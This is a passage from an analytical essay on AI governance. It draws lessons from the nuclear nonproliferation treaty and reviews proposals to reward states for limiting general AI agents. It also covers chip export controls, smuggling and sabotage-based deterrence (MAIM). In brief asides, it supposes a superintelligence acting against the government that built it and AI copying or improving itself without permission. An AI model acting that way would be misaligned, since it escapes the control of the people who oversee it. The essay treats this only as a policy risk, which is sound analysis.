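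The most careful attempt to measure the treaty's effect is a 2016 study by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, using its observable characteristics. They then compared pairs of similar countries in which only one had joined. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it.

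Selection could still produce this gap. Suppose the treaty has no effect, governments that secretly want a bomb pursue it in 10 percent of years, and all others never do. We would see the same two figures if 66.5 percent of the non-members wanted a bomb and only 11.4 percent of the members did. Matching is meant to remove such differences, but governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons, so researchers cannot match on it directly. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. The treaty therefore probably reduced weapons programmes, though perhaps by much less than a factor of six.

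The bargain may have worked by reassuring neighbours. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined a regional treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and Robichaud argues that such agreements prevented arms races that nobody wanted. These states were in a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do too, and they cooperated. Using data on violations of nonproliferation rules, Kaplow (2014) similarly finds that states' compliance depends on the regime's track record, because they expect others to treat the rules as they have in the past. In Dalrymple's terms, a better record gives each player more confidence in the others.

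### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. In a 2009 article and a later book, *Atomic Assistance*, he concluded that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that states were also more likely to seek weapons if they received technical help from the IAEA with the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers the production and reprocessing of reactor fuel.

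Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, disputes the conventional view that nuclear energy leads to bombs. His 2017 paper, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, compared countries that were generating nuclear electricity, or building reactors to do so, with countries that were not. The first group was not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries with a weapons programme, those that also had an energy programme were not significantly more likely to succeed.

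Miller gives two reasons. Building power reactors involves foreign suppliers, visible sites and inspections, which make it harder to hide a weapons programme. It also makes sanctions more damaging, since a country that has invested in reactors could lose fuel and equipment. In his account, these restraints exist largely because governments feared that reactors would spread nuclear weapons and took precautions.

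The findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measure different kinds of help. Training scientists or assisting with reprocessing gives a country knowledge that nobody can take back, while a power station keeps its owner dependent on suppliers for decades. Selection also affects these studies, since a government that already wants a bomb may ask for civilian help as a first step. Even so, the evidence suggests that an inducement is safer if the recipient must keep relying on the supplier for it.

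### Sanctions and alliances

Counting how often sanctions fail can understate their effect, because governments impose them only on countries that have gone ahead despite the threat, such as North Korea, whose programme they did not stop. Suppose ten countries consider building a bomb, and the threat of sanctions deters eight. If the other two accept the punishment and continue, sanctions will have failed in every case where governments imposed them, even though the threat stopped the other eight programmes.

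Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of American sanctions deterred states that depended heavily on the United States for trade and security from starting nuclear programmes after the late 1970s, when American laws made the threat credible. In his account, which draws on a sample of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, only inward-looking regimes with little to lose went ahead. Brown University's profile of his work, *Nicholas Miller*, reports that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have begun since.

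But dependence on the United States usually came with protection, and a protected country has less need for a bomb. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that security guarantees reduce the incentive to seek nuclear weapons, according to Gartzke and Kroenig's overview of research on the subject. The effects of dependence and protection are hard to separate statistically because the ally that offers protection can also threaten to withdraw it.

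Another political scientist, Andrew Coe, objected in a 2019 ISSF roundtable on Miller's book that nonproliferation was not just an American policy. He and Jane Vaynman see it as collusion between the superpowers, which shared an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else. Robichaud's history fits this view, since it describes the United States offering its allies protection if they gave up nuclear ambitions, while the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. If Coe is right, a similar AI regime would depend on the United States and China both wanting it and pressuring their partners.

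### Four cases

South Korea began working towards a bomb in the early 1970s, when the United States was reducing its forces there. It ratified the treaty in 1975 while still trying to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, and dropped the purchase the next year under American pressure. South Korean doubts about American protection remained. *Atomic Assurance*, a book on alliances and nuclear proliferation, opens with a 1977 meeting at which a South Korean nuclear scientist asked the American ambassador for the same "nuclear umbrella" that Japan had. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea was already under it.

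Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970 but secretly worked on nuclear weapons. It stopped for good only in 1988, after a senior scientist defected to the United States and Washington insisted that Taiwan close its main research reactor. Treaty membership was not enough to stop either government. Both gave in to an ally they could not risk losing, although they faced more dangerous neighbours than most countries do.

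North Korea had no such ties to the United States. It joined the treaty in 1985, and inspectors later found that it had secretly extracted plutonium. In 1994, it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The freeze lasted about eight years, so the offer had an effect. But the reactors fell far behind schedule, and the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The deal collapsed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

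Iran's case shows the risk of relying on another kind of inducement, relief from sanctions. In 2015, Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and more inspections in return for that relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. A state has little reason to comply if it expects to be punished either way, and Miller (2019) warns that sanctions lose much of their value if the United States cannot credibly promise to lift them.

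### The treaty in 2026

The treaty has 191 parties and no expiry date, but its members can no longer agree on how to carry it out. Their latest review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without a joint statement, the third failure in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes a dispute over one sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the final draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

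That may be too gloomy. The treaty remains in force without a joint statement, and delegates expressed general support for it throughout the conference. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that single regional disputes also caused the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022, and thinks such conferences should not focus on these disputes. Six months later, though, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist*, still found divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses, all three parts of the bargain.

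The attacks could do more lasting damage than the missing statement. Iran's sites were under IAEA safeguards when two nuclear-armed states bombed them. Defenders of the attacks can reply that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. But a government deciding whether to declare its facilities will now also consider that the information it gives inspectors could be used to choose targets. Governments could draw a similar lesson from the war in Ukraine, where Russia used nuclear threats to discourage others from intervening. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, still does not expect nuclear weapons to spread widely, partly because governments have managed several of the same pressures before.

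### How far the comparison with AI holds

A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only specialized plants can make. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, which also come from a handful of factories. But each new bomb needs more of this material, whereas a trained model can be copied onto any suitable computer. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing needed for a given AI capability, while the amount of plutonium a bomb needs stays much the same. Controls on chips could therefore delay the first dangerous model, but would do much less once somebody had released it.

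Civilian and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while weapons typically use about 90 percent, and an inspector can measure the difference. A general AI agent that writes medical software can also write malicious code. Robichaud notes that separating civilian and military AI would not solve the problem, because a misaligned civilian system could be just as dangerous. He also points out that inspectors know what a safe reactor looks like, whereas there was no consensus about which AI activities were unsafe.

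A few companies, mostly in two countries, train the most capable AI models, so fewer parties would have to agree at first to control them than had to agree to the NPT in 1968. Less capable models would be harder to control because anyone can download one. The NPT, by contrast, relies on governments, and a government that controls its uranium can usually control everyone who might build a bomb on its territory.

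Nuclear projects are also easier to detect than AI projects, at least at the end. Seismometers around the world pick up a test explosion, but a laboratory can finish training a dangerous model without any outward sign. The earlier stages are more alike. Satellite images show reactors and large data centres, while centrifuge plants and small data centres are hard to find.

The comparison is weakest for countries that already have the technology. The NPT required nothing immediate of the five nuclear-weapon states, and the American and Soviet arsenals still held about 57,000 weapons when the Cold War ended. It succeeded in stopping other countries from following. An AI treaty would have to stop the leading countries from building something more dangerous, which the nonproliferation bargain never attempted. But those countries have one reason for restraint that the nuclear powers lacked, because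 a superintelligence might act against the government that built it.

Robichaud is somewhat encouraged that the early rules were weak but became stricter as shocks such as India's test and the discovery of Iraq's programme alarmed governments. But that took about three decades, and AI development may not allow that much time.

### How much the benefits mattered

Nobody has measured how much the offer of peaceful technology contributed to nuclear restraint, but it was probably a small share. Only about 30 countries generate nuclear electricity, so the promise of power stations cannot explain why 191 joined the treaty. Countries outside the treaty could also gain access. In 2008, the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their rules and opened civilian trade to it, although it had never joined and had tested nuclear weapons. The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty would be stricter, since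 only its members could own AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

It seems to have mattered more that many governments did not want a bomb, or did not want one as long as their neighbours had none, and that some of those that did want one feared losing an ally's protection. Civilian technology helped mainly when it made the recipient more dependent on its ally, and it did harm when it enabled the recipient to make bomb fuel on its own. Rewards offered in specific deals, as with North Korea and Iran, brought several years of restraint, which ended after one or both sides stopped keeping to the terms.

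An incentive modelled on the better cases would be a continuing AI service that the supplier could withdraw and that would not teach the recipient how to build a general agent. It might work on countries that rely on others for advanced AI. The United States and China are different, because neither depends on a protector as South Korea did. Each could most usefully offer to restrain itself in ways the other can check.

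## What could verified AI offer in return for restraint?

States could offer each other verified AI, among other benefits, in return for limits on general agents. Four proposals describe such an exchange in some detail, and they differ most in how much restraint recipients would have to accept.

### The proposed exchanges

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposes a group founded by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would hold their own developers to common safety standards, share the benefits of safe frontier AI, and prevent non-members from obtaining high-risk AI. The shared benefits would compensate members for keeping the other two commitments. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of frontier chips and software. This threat is serious because the United States and its allies in Asia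 and Europe contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes chips themselves as the reward. An international agency would set safety standards and monitor compliance. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that met those standards. This would hardly affect ordinary computing, since these chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips. Both O'Keefe and Belfield would let members keep developing frontier AI under safety rules.

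MIRI asks for a halt to progress towards superintelligence. In return, coalition members could use its supervised computing clusters for socially beneficial applications. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share the costs of monitoring, which are large for a small economy.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making equipment freely among its members and deny them to adversaries. Members would also defend each other and spread AI's economic benefits, for example by harmonizing their approval of new medicines. They would have to test dangerous models and reject AI-powered repression, but none would have to stop building general agents. An earlier version, quoted in *The Hopium Wars*, stated more bluntly that outsiders would have to "give up competing with democracies". Amodei was offering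 benefits for joining a bloc and asking for restraint mainly from those who are behind. The speed limit he later called for would apply to the leaders too.

Current American policy also rewards countries more for aligning with the United States than for restraint. The government's AI Action Plan, quoted by MeriTalk, aims to turn the American lead in chips, data centres and models into "an enduring global alliance". The Jerusalem Post carries a Reuters report on a draft American letter about Pax Silica, an agreement that steers partners towards joint projects and export controls. Under the draft, members could not also take part in "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones.

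Ryan (2026) objects in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that Amodei's plan treats developing countries only as recipients of whatever the coalition chooses to distribute. They would have little reason to obey rules they had no part in writing, and a closed group could not inspect many of the places where the risks arise. O'Keefe partly anticipates this objection by letting recipients lead in deciding which benefits they want.

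None of the four plans requires a mathematical proof of safety. Verified systems would have to compete with the other things a state could offer.

### What a state could hand over

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. A useful inducement has to be valuable to the recipient, possible to withhold from a state that breaks the deal, and safe to hand over, and few of the candidates do well on all three.

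| Offer | Value to the recipient | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Is it safe to hand over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified applications | High where services are poor | Updates, but not the installed copy | Mostly |
| Access to general models | High, but often on sale anyway | Yes, at once | Only with monitoring |
| Cloud computing | High | Yes, at once | Fairly, with monitoring |
| AI chips | Very high | Future deliveries; installed chips only with special hardware | Risky |
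| Assurance tools | Moderate | No, if they are open source | Mostly |
| Money | High for poor states | Future payments | Fairly, but it could fund a secret project |
| Security guarantees | Very high for threatened states | Yes | Could draw the supplier into a war |

A verified grid controller is safer to give away than a general model because it does only one job. The supplier could not easily take the controller back, but could refuse to provide new proofs when the grid changes. Few governments would accept a controller that a foreign power could switch off. The supplier could make the offer more acceptable by promising to leave the installed version running and withhold only improvements.

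A supplier can easily withdraw access to a general model, but the recipient can often buy that access already. According to Dennis and colleagues, ChatGPT was available in all but seven UN member states in January 2025, though not in some parts of Ukraine. The supplier could offer lower prices or a better model than the one on sale. But if the deal is meant to limit general agents, it makes little sense to reward signatories with a more capable one.

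Cloud computing is a better reward than chips because the recipient keeps depending on the supplier. A power station was a safer reward than training in reprocessing for the same reason. Belfield argues that chips also create dependence, because they go out of date too quickly to be stockpiled. That is true for a company that wants to stay at the frontier, but a state that kept 10,000 H100s after breaking a deal could exceed MIRI's training cap in about three days, long before the loss of new deliveries did it much harm.

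Money or electricity might be worth more to many poor countries than any AI. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 percent were online in 2023. Dennis and colleagues therefore suggest combining AI benefits with investment in networks and affordable devices.

### Why an offer is worth less than its price

The full value of a package overstates how much restraint it can buy. Suppose the package is worth B to the recipient, who could get a fraction f of it without any deal, and who thinks the supplier will keep its promise with probability q. If accepting restraint costs the recipient C, the package is enough to persuade it only when

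$$q\,(1-f)\,B > C$$

For example, a package might be worth $1 billion a year. If the recipient could get 60 percent of it on the open market and puts the chance of delivery at 70 percent, the offer is worth only $280 million a year as an inducement.

The formula also rules out ARIA's toolkit as a conditional reward. Under Ammann's May 2026 thesis, the programme's tools for modelling and proof are open source or permissively licensed by default, so that others can check, reuse and extend them. A state that rejects every limit on AI can download the tools on the same terms as one that accepts them, so f is 1 and the inducement is zero, however useful the tools are.

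Free tools can still help by lowering C. A state that agrees to run only verified AI has to produce proofs, which is cheaper if the software for writing and checking them is free.

### Defences that everyone should have

The conflict between sharing benefits openly and making them conditional is sharpest for defensive tools. If a coalition withheld a repair for widely used software from a state that refused to join, attackers could take over that state's computers and use them against the coalition. Withholding DNA synthesizers that reject dangerous orders would be worse, since an epidemic that started in the excluded state could reach everyone. A threat to withhold these tools would also be hard to believe, because carrying it out would harm the coalition itself.

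Rivals already share some protection for this reason. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. A leading state could share techniques that stop AI from copying or improving itself without permission, provided they lower the risk for everyone and reveal no commercial or military secrets. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which drew on games in which players acted out an AI race, concluded that some players should fund shared safety research even if others free-ride on it.

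Giving away the best defences weakens the giver's bargaining power, since a state that receives them free has one less reason to accept limits. It is sensible to give everyone whatever protects other people from the recipient's mistakes, and to attach conditions to benefits that mainly make the recipient richer. Patches, pathogen screening and proof checkers would then be free, while subsidized computing, commercial applications and expert help in modelling a country's power grid could be conditional.

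ARIA's programme allows for this, because the applications it funds may have proprietary parts. But if its tools make verification cheap, other companies could build competing applications and sell them to anyone. The conditional reward would then lose value as the open tools improved.

Medicine does not fit the division well. A cure mainly benefits the person who takes it, so a coalition could withhold it from a refusing state without endangering its own members. Patients there would suffer for a decision they may have had no say in, and the coalition would probably lose support abroad.

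### Who would accept the price

States far from the frontier would be the easiest to persuade. A country with no large data centre gives up almost nothing today by promising not to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP, and it could gain a lot from cheap computing or better public services. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also predicts that benefit-sharing would mainly attract states that are not at the forefront.

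Their signatures would still be useful. Belfield warns of "compute havens", countries whose weak rules would attract AI developers as tax havens attract money. But even poor countries may see a larger loss in the long run if the deal prevents them from building their own AI industry. Dennis and colleagues warn that a supplier could use benefits to coerce recipients, or deepen their dependence by requiring them to buy only its cloud services.

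States that buy many chips without leading in AI are harder to satisfy. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends offering other countries valuable AI applications so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing. For the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, it recommends partnerships on secure data centres, with safeguards to keep the two countries from overtaking the United States in computing. Verified applications could help satisfy governments that mainly want better services, but they would do less for those that want the prestige or military power that comes from training their own models.

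The leaders would give up far more, and their restraint matters most. Ammann's thesis, one of the few published sources to estimate what verified AI could earn, puts the benefits in fields such as grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials at hundreds of millions of pounds a year. It lists 39 example applications. If each was worth £500 million, a generous assumption because several overlap, the total would be about £20 billion a year. The original thesis's condition is that verified AI be worth at least 5 percent as much as unconstrained AI. A total of £20 billion would meet it only if unconstrained AI was worth no more than about £390 billion a year, or less than half a percent of world output.

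The result changes greatly if the estimate covers only Britain, which produces roughly 3 percent of world output. The 39 applications would then be worth about £600 billion a year worldwide, and verified AI would meet the 5 percent condition even if unconstrained AI were worth about £12 trillion a year, some 13 percent of world output. So verified AI might be valuable enough to make a long period of restraint bearable for the world as a whole.

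Verified AI would still be a poor inducement for a leading country, which can build it without signing anything. Nobody can reward the United States with grid software that American companies could write themselves, particularly when the tools are free. Leading firms are in the same position, and they also have investments to protect. Belfield estimated in 2024 that, if trends continued, a frontier training run in 2030 would require cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Under a cap, firms could use their chips to run permitted models, but they might never earn what they had expected from larger ones.

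Because AI also confers military power, verified AI would have to offer even more in return for restraint. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. In May 2026, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Anyone who believes this would not give up the lead for a share of the profits from better hospitals and railways.

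*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China and notes that each side's incentives may depend sensitively on that gap. The leader would want assurance that it will not be overtaken, and the follower that the leader will not use a pause to make its advantage permanent. They would get these assurances only from limits that each side can check.

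Benefits could still make such a bargain easier. Access to advanced chips is probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer China and later withhold. Belfield's agreement would allow this in principle, because it includes a way to loosen export controls once a state proves that it complies. The offer will lose value if China makes comparable chips itself, and it is dangerous because chips delivered under the deal would help China race if the deal collapsed. Supervised cloud computing would carry less risk, but China would have to depend on its rival.

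The leaders could also promise to share their gains, which would make coming second less frightening. In Dalrymple's game, when the loser gets a larger share, each player needs less confidence in the other. But Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing AI technology makes a race more intense, because it narrows the gap and gives the laggard a better chance of winning. Sharing money or finished medicines would be less likely to have this effect.

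### Doubts on both sides

Recipients have good reason to doubt that supplies will continue. In its last days in office, the Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups with different access to American AI chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported on 8 May, a week before the rule was due to take effect, that the Trump administration intended to repeal it. A country that had planned its data centres around the rule would have had to redo its plans within months. Dennis and colleagues add that a broken promise can leave recipients more vulnerable than if they had never relied on it.

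Suppliers have the opposite worry. O'Keefe warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the computing power or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) it received. Smugglers might also divert chips to countries outside the deal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how agreements that rely only on verification become unstable if states think a partner could suddenly defect.

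If a chip went missing, Belfield would hold its last recorded owner responsible. A chip could also confirm its location by answering a coded message, since a longer delay would show that it was farther away than it should be. Chips that need regular permission to keep working would protect the supplier best, but they make the recipient's doubts worse, because the supplier could shut down a country's hospitals during a trade dispute. Under MIRI's treaty, a departing state would help neutralize its own computing clusters during the 12-month notice period, which only works if that state cooperates.

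### Staged delivery, escrow and joint ownership

Delivering benefits in stages limits what either side can lose. Suppose a supplier provides $1.2 billion of computing in 24 monthly portions of $50 million. A recipient that openly broke the deal would keep at most one unearned portion, and if the supplier stopped delivering, the recipient would have gone only a month unpaid for its restraint. The recipient should take reversible steps first, such as switching off and sealing chips before destroying any. An agreement with no fixed final delivery is better, because a recipient that has received everything has no further benefits to lose by breaking the deal.

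Delivering benefits in stages does little against secret violations. If investigators needed five years to find a hidden site, the supplier would pay the violator about $3 billion before they found it. Conditional benefits therefore need good inspections.

Escrow, in which a neutral third party holds assets until agreed conditions are met, mainly protects the recipient. The supplier could deposit enough money to replace a year or two of the recipient's computing. If the supplier cut off a recipient that inspectors had found compliant, the third party would pay the deposit to the recipient. This would make a cutoff expensive and give the recipient time to find another supplier, though a future president could still change the policy. Escrow is unsuitable for the weights of a dangerous model because nobody could recall them after release.

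States could also own the computing jointly. Dennis and colleagues suggest a shared pool, funded the way European countries fund the physics laboratory CERN, with access based on agreed criteria. The owners could put it in a third country and use what Belfield calls multiparty control, under which a large training run could start only after every party approved it. A host that seized the building could not start such a run alone. But any owner could also block the others, so a political dispute might leave expensive machines idle. Ordinary services would need a guaranteed minimum of computing that no single owner could veto.

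All these arrangements depend on each side being able to punish the other for cheating. A supplier with vastly more capable AI than everyone else might no longer care about a lost deposit, a court ruling or its reputation. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* describes getting parties to honour such agreements as a central challenge. Amodei's coalition is particularly weak on this point because, as it pulled further ahead, it would have more to share, but others could do less if it decided not to share. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the offer if the coalition also accepted a limit on its own AI that they could check.

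## What happens if some states or firms refuse?

Some states will refuse any limits on general AI agents, whatever others offer them, and some firms will move abroad to escape such limits. The damage a holdout can do depends mainly on how many advanced chips it controls and whether it can replace them.

### Four kinds of holdout

The United States or China could defeat the arrangement alone, because each has enough chips and researchers to train frontier models and armed forces strong enough to make others hesitate to interfere. MIRI accepts that if only the leading country halts, the country in second place will catch up and carry on.

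A middle power with large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, could build a general AI agent despite a chip embargo only if it already had enough chips to finish before they wore out. Most such countries depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. Together, the two could put great pressure on such a country, but if only one acted, the other could keep supplying it.

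A firm that relocates can take its staff and copies of its models, but usually not its data centres. In a country with few chips, it could not train a frontier model quickly, though it might still invent methods that make training cheaper for everyone. MIRI points out that few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful of emigrants could greatly help a country that refuses restraints. Its draft treaty would therefore forbid people and companies from member states to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere, and researchers who moved abroad to do such work would risk arrest.

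A group could adapt a downloadable model for hacking or for help with weapons, and no coalition could take the model back. This would defeat an arrangement meant to keep today's models away from criminals. Such a group would not threaten a halt to superintelligence development, because it cannot train a more capable model than the leading laboratories have.

### The case for a partial coalition

MIRI argues that a halt can work without every country joining. If the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, it would contain nearly all the firms that design advanced chips, make them, or build chipmaking machines. Outsiders could hardly produce competitive chips, and their existing ones would gradually fail or become obsolete. Because members would monitor how their own chips were used, outsiders could not secretly rent them. Members would also ban imports of AI services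 from outsiders, so that foreign firms could not undercut members' firms by ignoring safety rules. They would pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make those developers more expensive for outsiders to hire.

MIRI also describes how holdouts could break the coalition from outside. Monitoring them costs money, and a small coalition has few members to share the expense. A member might secretly move its research to a holdout's territory. Firms that lose customers to unregulated rivals would lobby their governments to leave. The most serious danger is that a holdout rushes to build superintelligence and members, doubting that they can stop it, abandon the agreement and race too, which is how cooperation fails in a stag hunt.

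The argument is persuasive for countries that have few chips today. But it depends on China joining the coalition, because China is the only likely holdout trying to reproduce every step of the chip supply chain. Without China, the coalition would have to rely on controls like those the United States already uses.

### What American export controls have achieved

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. On 19 November 2026, a new rule closed much of this gap. The US Commerce Department's export-control agency says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

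According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Computing is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. Centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

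Chinese laboratories expect delays. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot AI thinks the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The rule could also push Z.AI's next flagship model, which was planned for November, into 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that Chinese models could be up to nine months behind their competitors.

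These are early forecasts, and the ones about Moonshot and Z.AI come from unnamed sources. They also reflect both chip controls and OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at stopping rivals from distilling their models, which one of the sources blamed for part of Z.AI's delay. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* likewise attributes the pressure to both the government and the American laboratories. A coalition could use both methods, but the reports do not show how much chip controls would achieve by themselves.

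A delay of six to nine months would be useful during a negotiation, but it is short compared with a 20-year halt. Pressure also encourages China to become self-sufficient in chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it may buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own. He thought it was probably "many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If he is right, the controls will stay effective for some time but lose their effect as Chinese chips improve.

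The rule was not designed to enforce a limit on general agents. China cannot regain access to the chips by accepting such a limit, and American companies can still race to build the agents. The threshold also suits some limits better than others. A site with 760 H100s could reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 38 days, but would need about a century to reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷.

### Smuggling, cheaper training and downloadable models

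Smuggling weakens any export control. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s and had a single owner, they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about seven months, but in practice they go to many buyers. To limit this smuggling, the November rule requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where American officials see a risk of diversion.

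Better methods also help a holdout that cannot get more chips. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, 10,000 chips can do after two years what 90,000 could do at the start. Engineers who are short of chips have a strong reason to look for such savings. Z.AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), match models with two to three trillion.

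Some American companies, in turn, depend on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive said that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. MIRI's proposed import ban could stop a company from buying a service run in China, but it would be much harder to enforce against a model that the company had already downloaded. Businesses that had built products on such models would also oppose the ban.

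Downloads and theft also let a holdout skip the expensive training that chip controls are meant to prevent. A coalition would therefore have to protect the weights of its best models as carefully as its chips. The November rule instead formally removes an American export control on model weights, which the Biden administration had introduced and the Trump administration had decided not to enforce.

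### Sanctions, sabotage and force

If export controls are not enough, Article XII of MIRI's draft allows members to go further when they have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. They could freeze assets, restrict trade, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. In an emergency, or after trying everything else, they could also carry out limited cyber or military operations against the facilities involved. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, minimize harm to others and stop once the dangerous work stops.

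The draft's Executive Council would then review whether the attack had been necessary, proportionate and properly aimed. This is a weak check on the United States and China, since either could presumably veto a finding against itself. The legal basis for attacking a state that has not signed is also doubtful, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of non-members. MIRI cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for lawful force, but under Chapter VII the Security Council must authorize the force, and any of its five permanent members can veto that.

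Sanctions and sabotage have a mixed record. MIRI points to North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that seek dangerous technology. Sanctions failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. The world survived that failure, but MIRI believes a single superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. Sabotage mostly delays a program, and the saboteur has to keep doing it.

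### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could restrain the leading states without any treaty. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state seeking AI dominance threatens every other state, because it could lose control of its AI or use it to dominate them. Its rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this has less reason to begin. They think this deterrence already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

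They describe a ladder of increasingly severe attacks:

1. Spies read a laboratory's messages and infiltrate its buildings.
2. Saboteurs secretly steal model weights, spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or their power plants, or delete code.
4. Armed forces strike the data centres or power plants.
5. States attack many data centres at once or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

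They believe attackers would have the advantage. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it. Training runs also fail unpredictably even without interference, which helps hackers hide their sabotage.

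Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban, and because a treaty without verification or the threat of force would not last. Their plan, MAIM, still needs a good deal of cooperation. States would have to make clear what would provoke an attack, agree not to fortify their data centres, build them far from cities, and perhaps accept inspections so that rivals do not attack ordinary AI services. MIRI's draft contains many of the same elements but starts with an agreed limit. The advantage is that everyone knows in advance which projects are forbidden, whereas under MAIM each state decides for itself which rival projects are intolerable.

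Critics doubt that states could see enough to act in time. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that MAIM has an "observability problem". A decisive advance might come from a better algorithm rather than a huge new data centre, so a rival could strike too late or destroy something harmless. Critics also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about how likely preventive war is. A government that doubts superintelligence would bring dominance has little reason to attack a nuclear power, so its threat to do so would not be believable.

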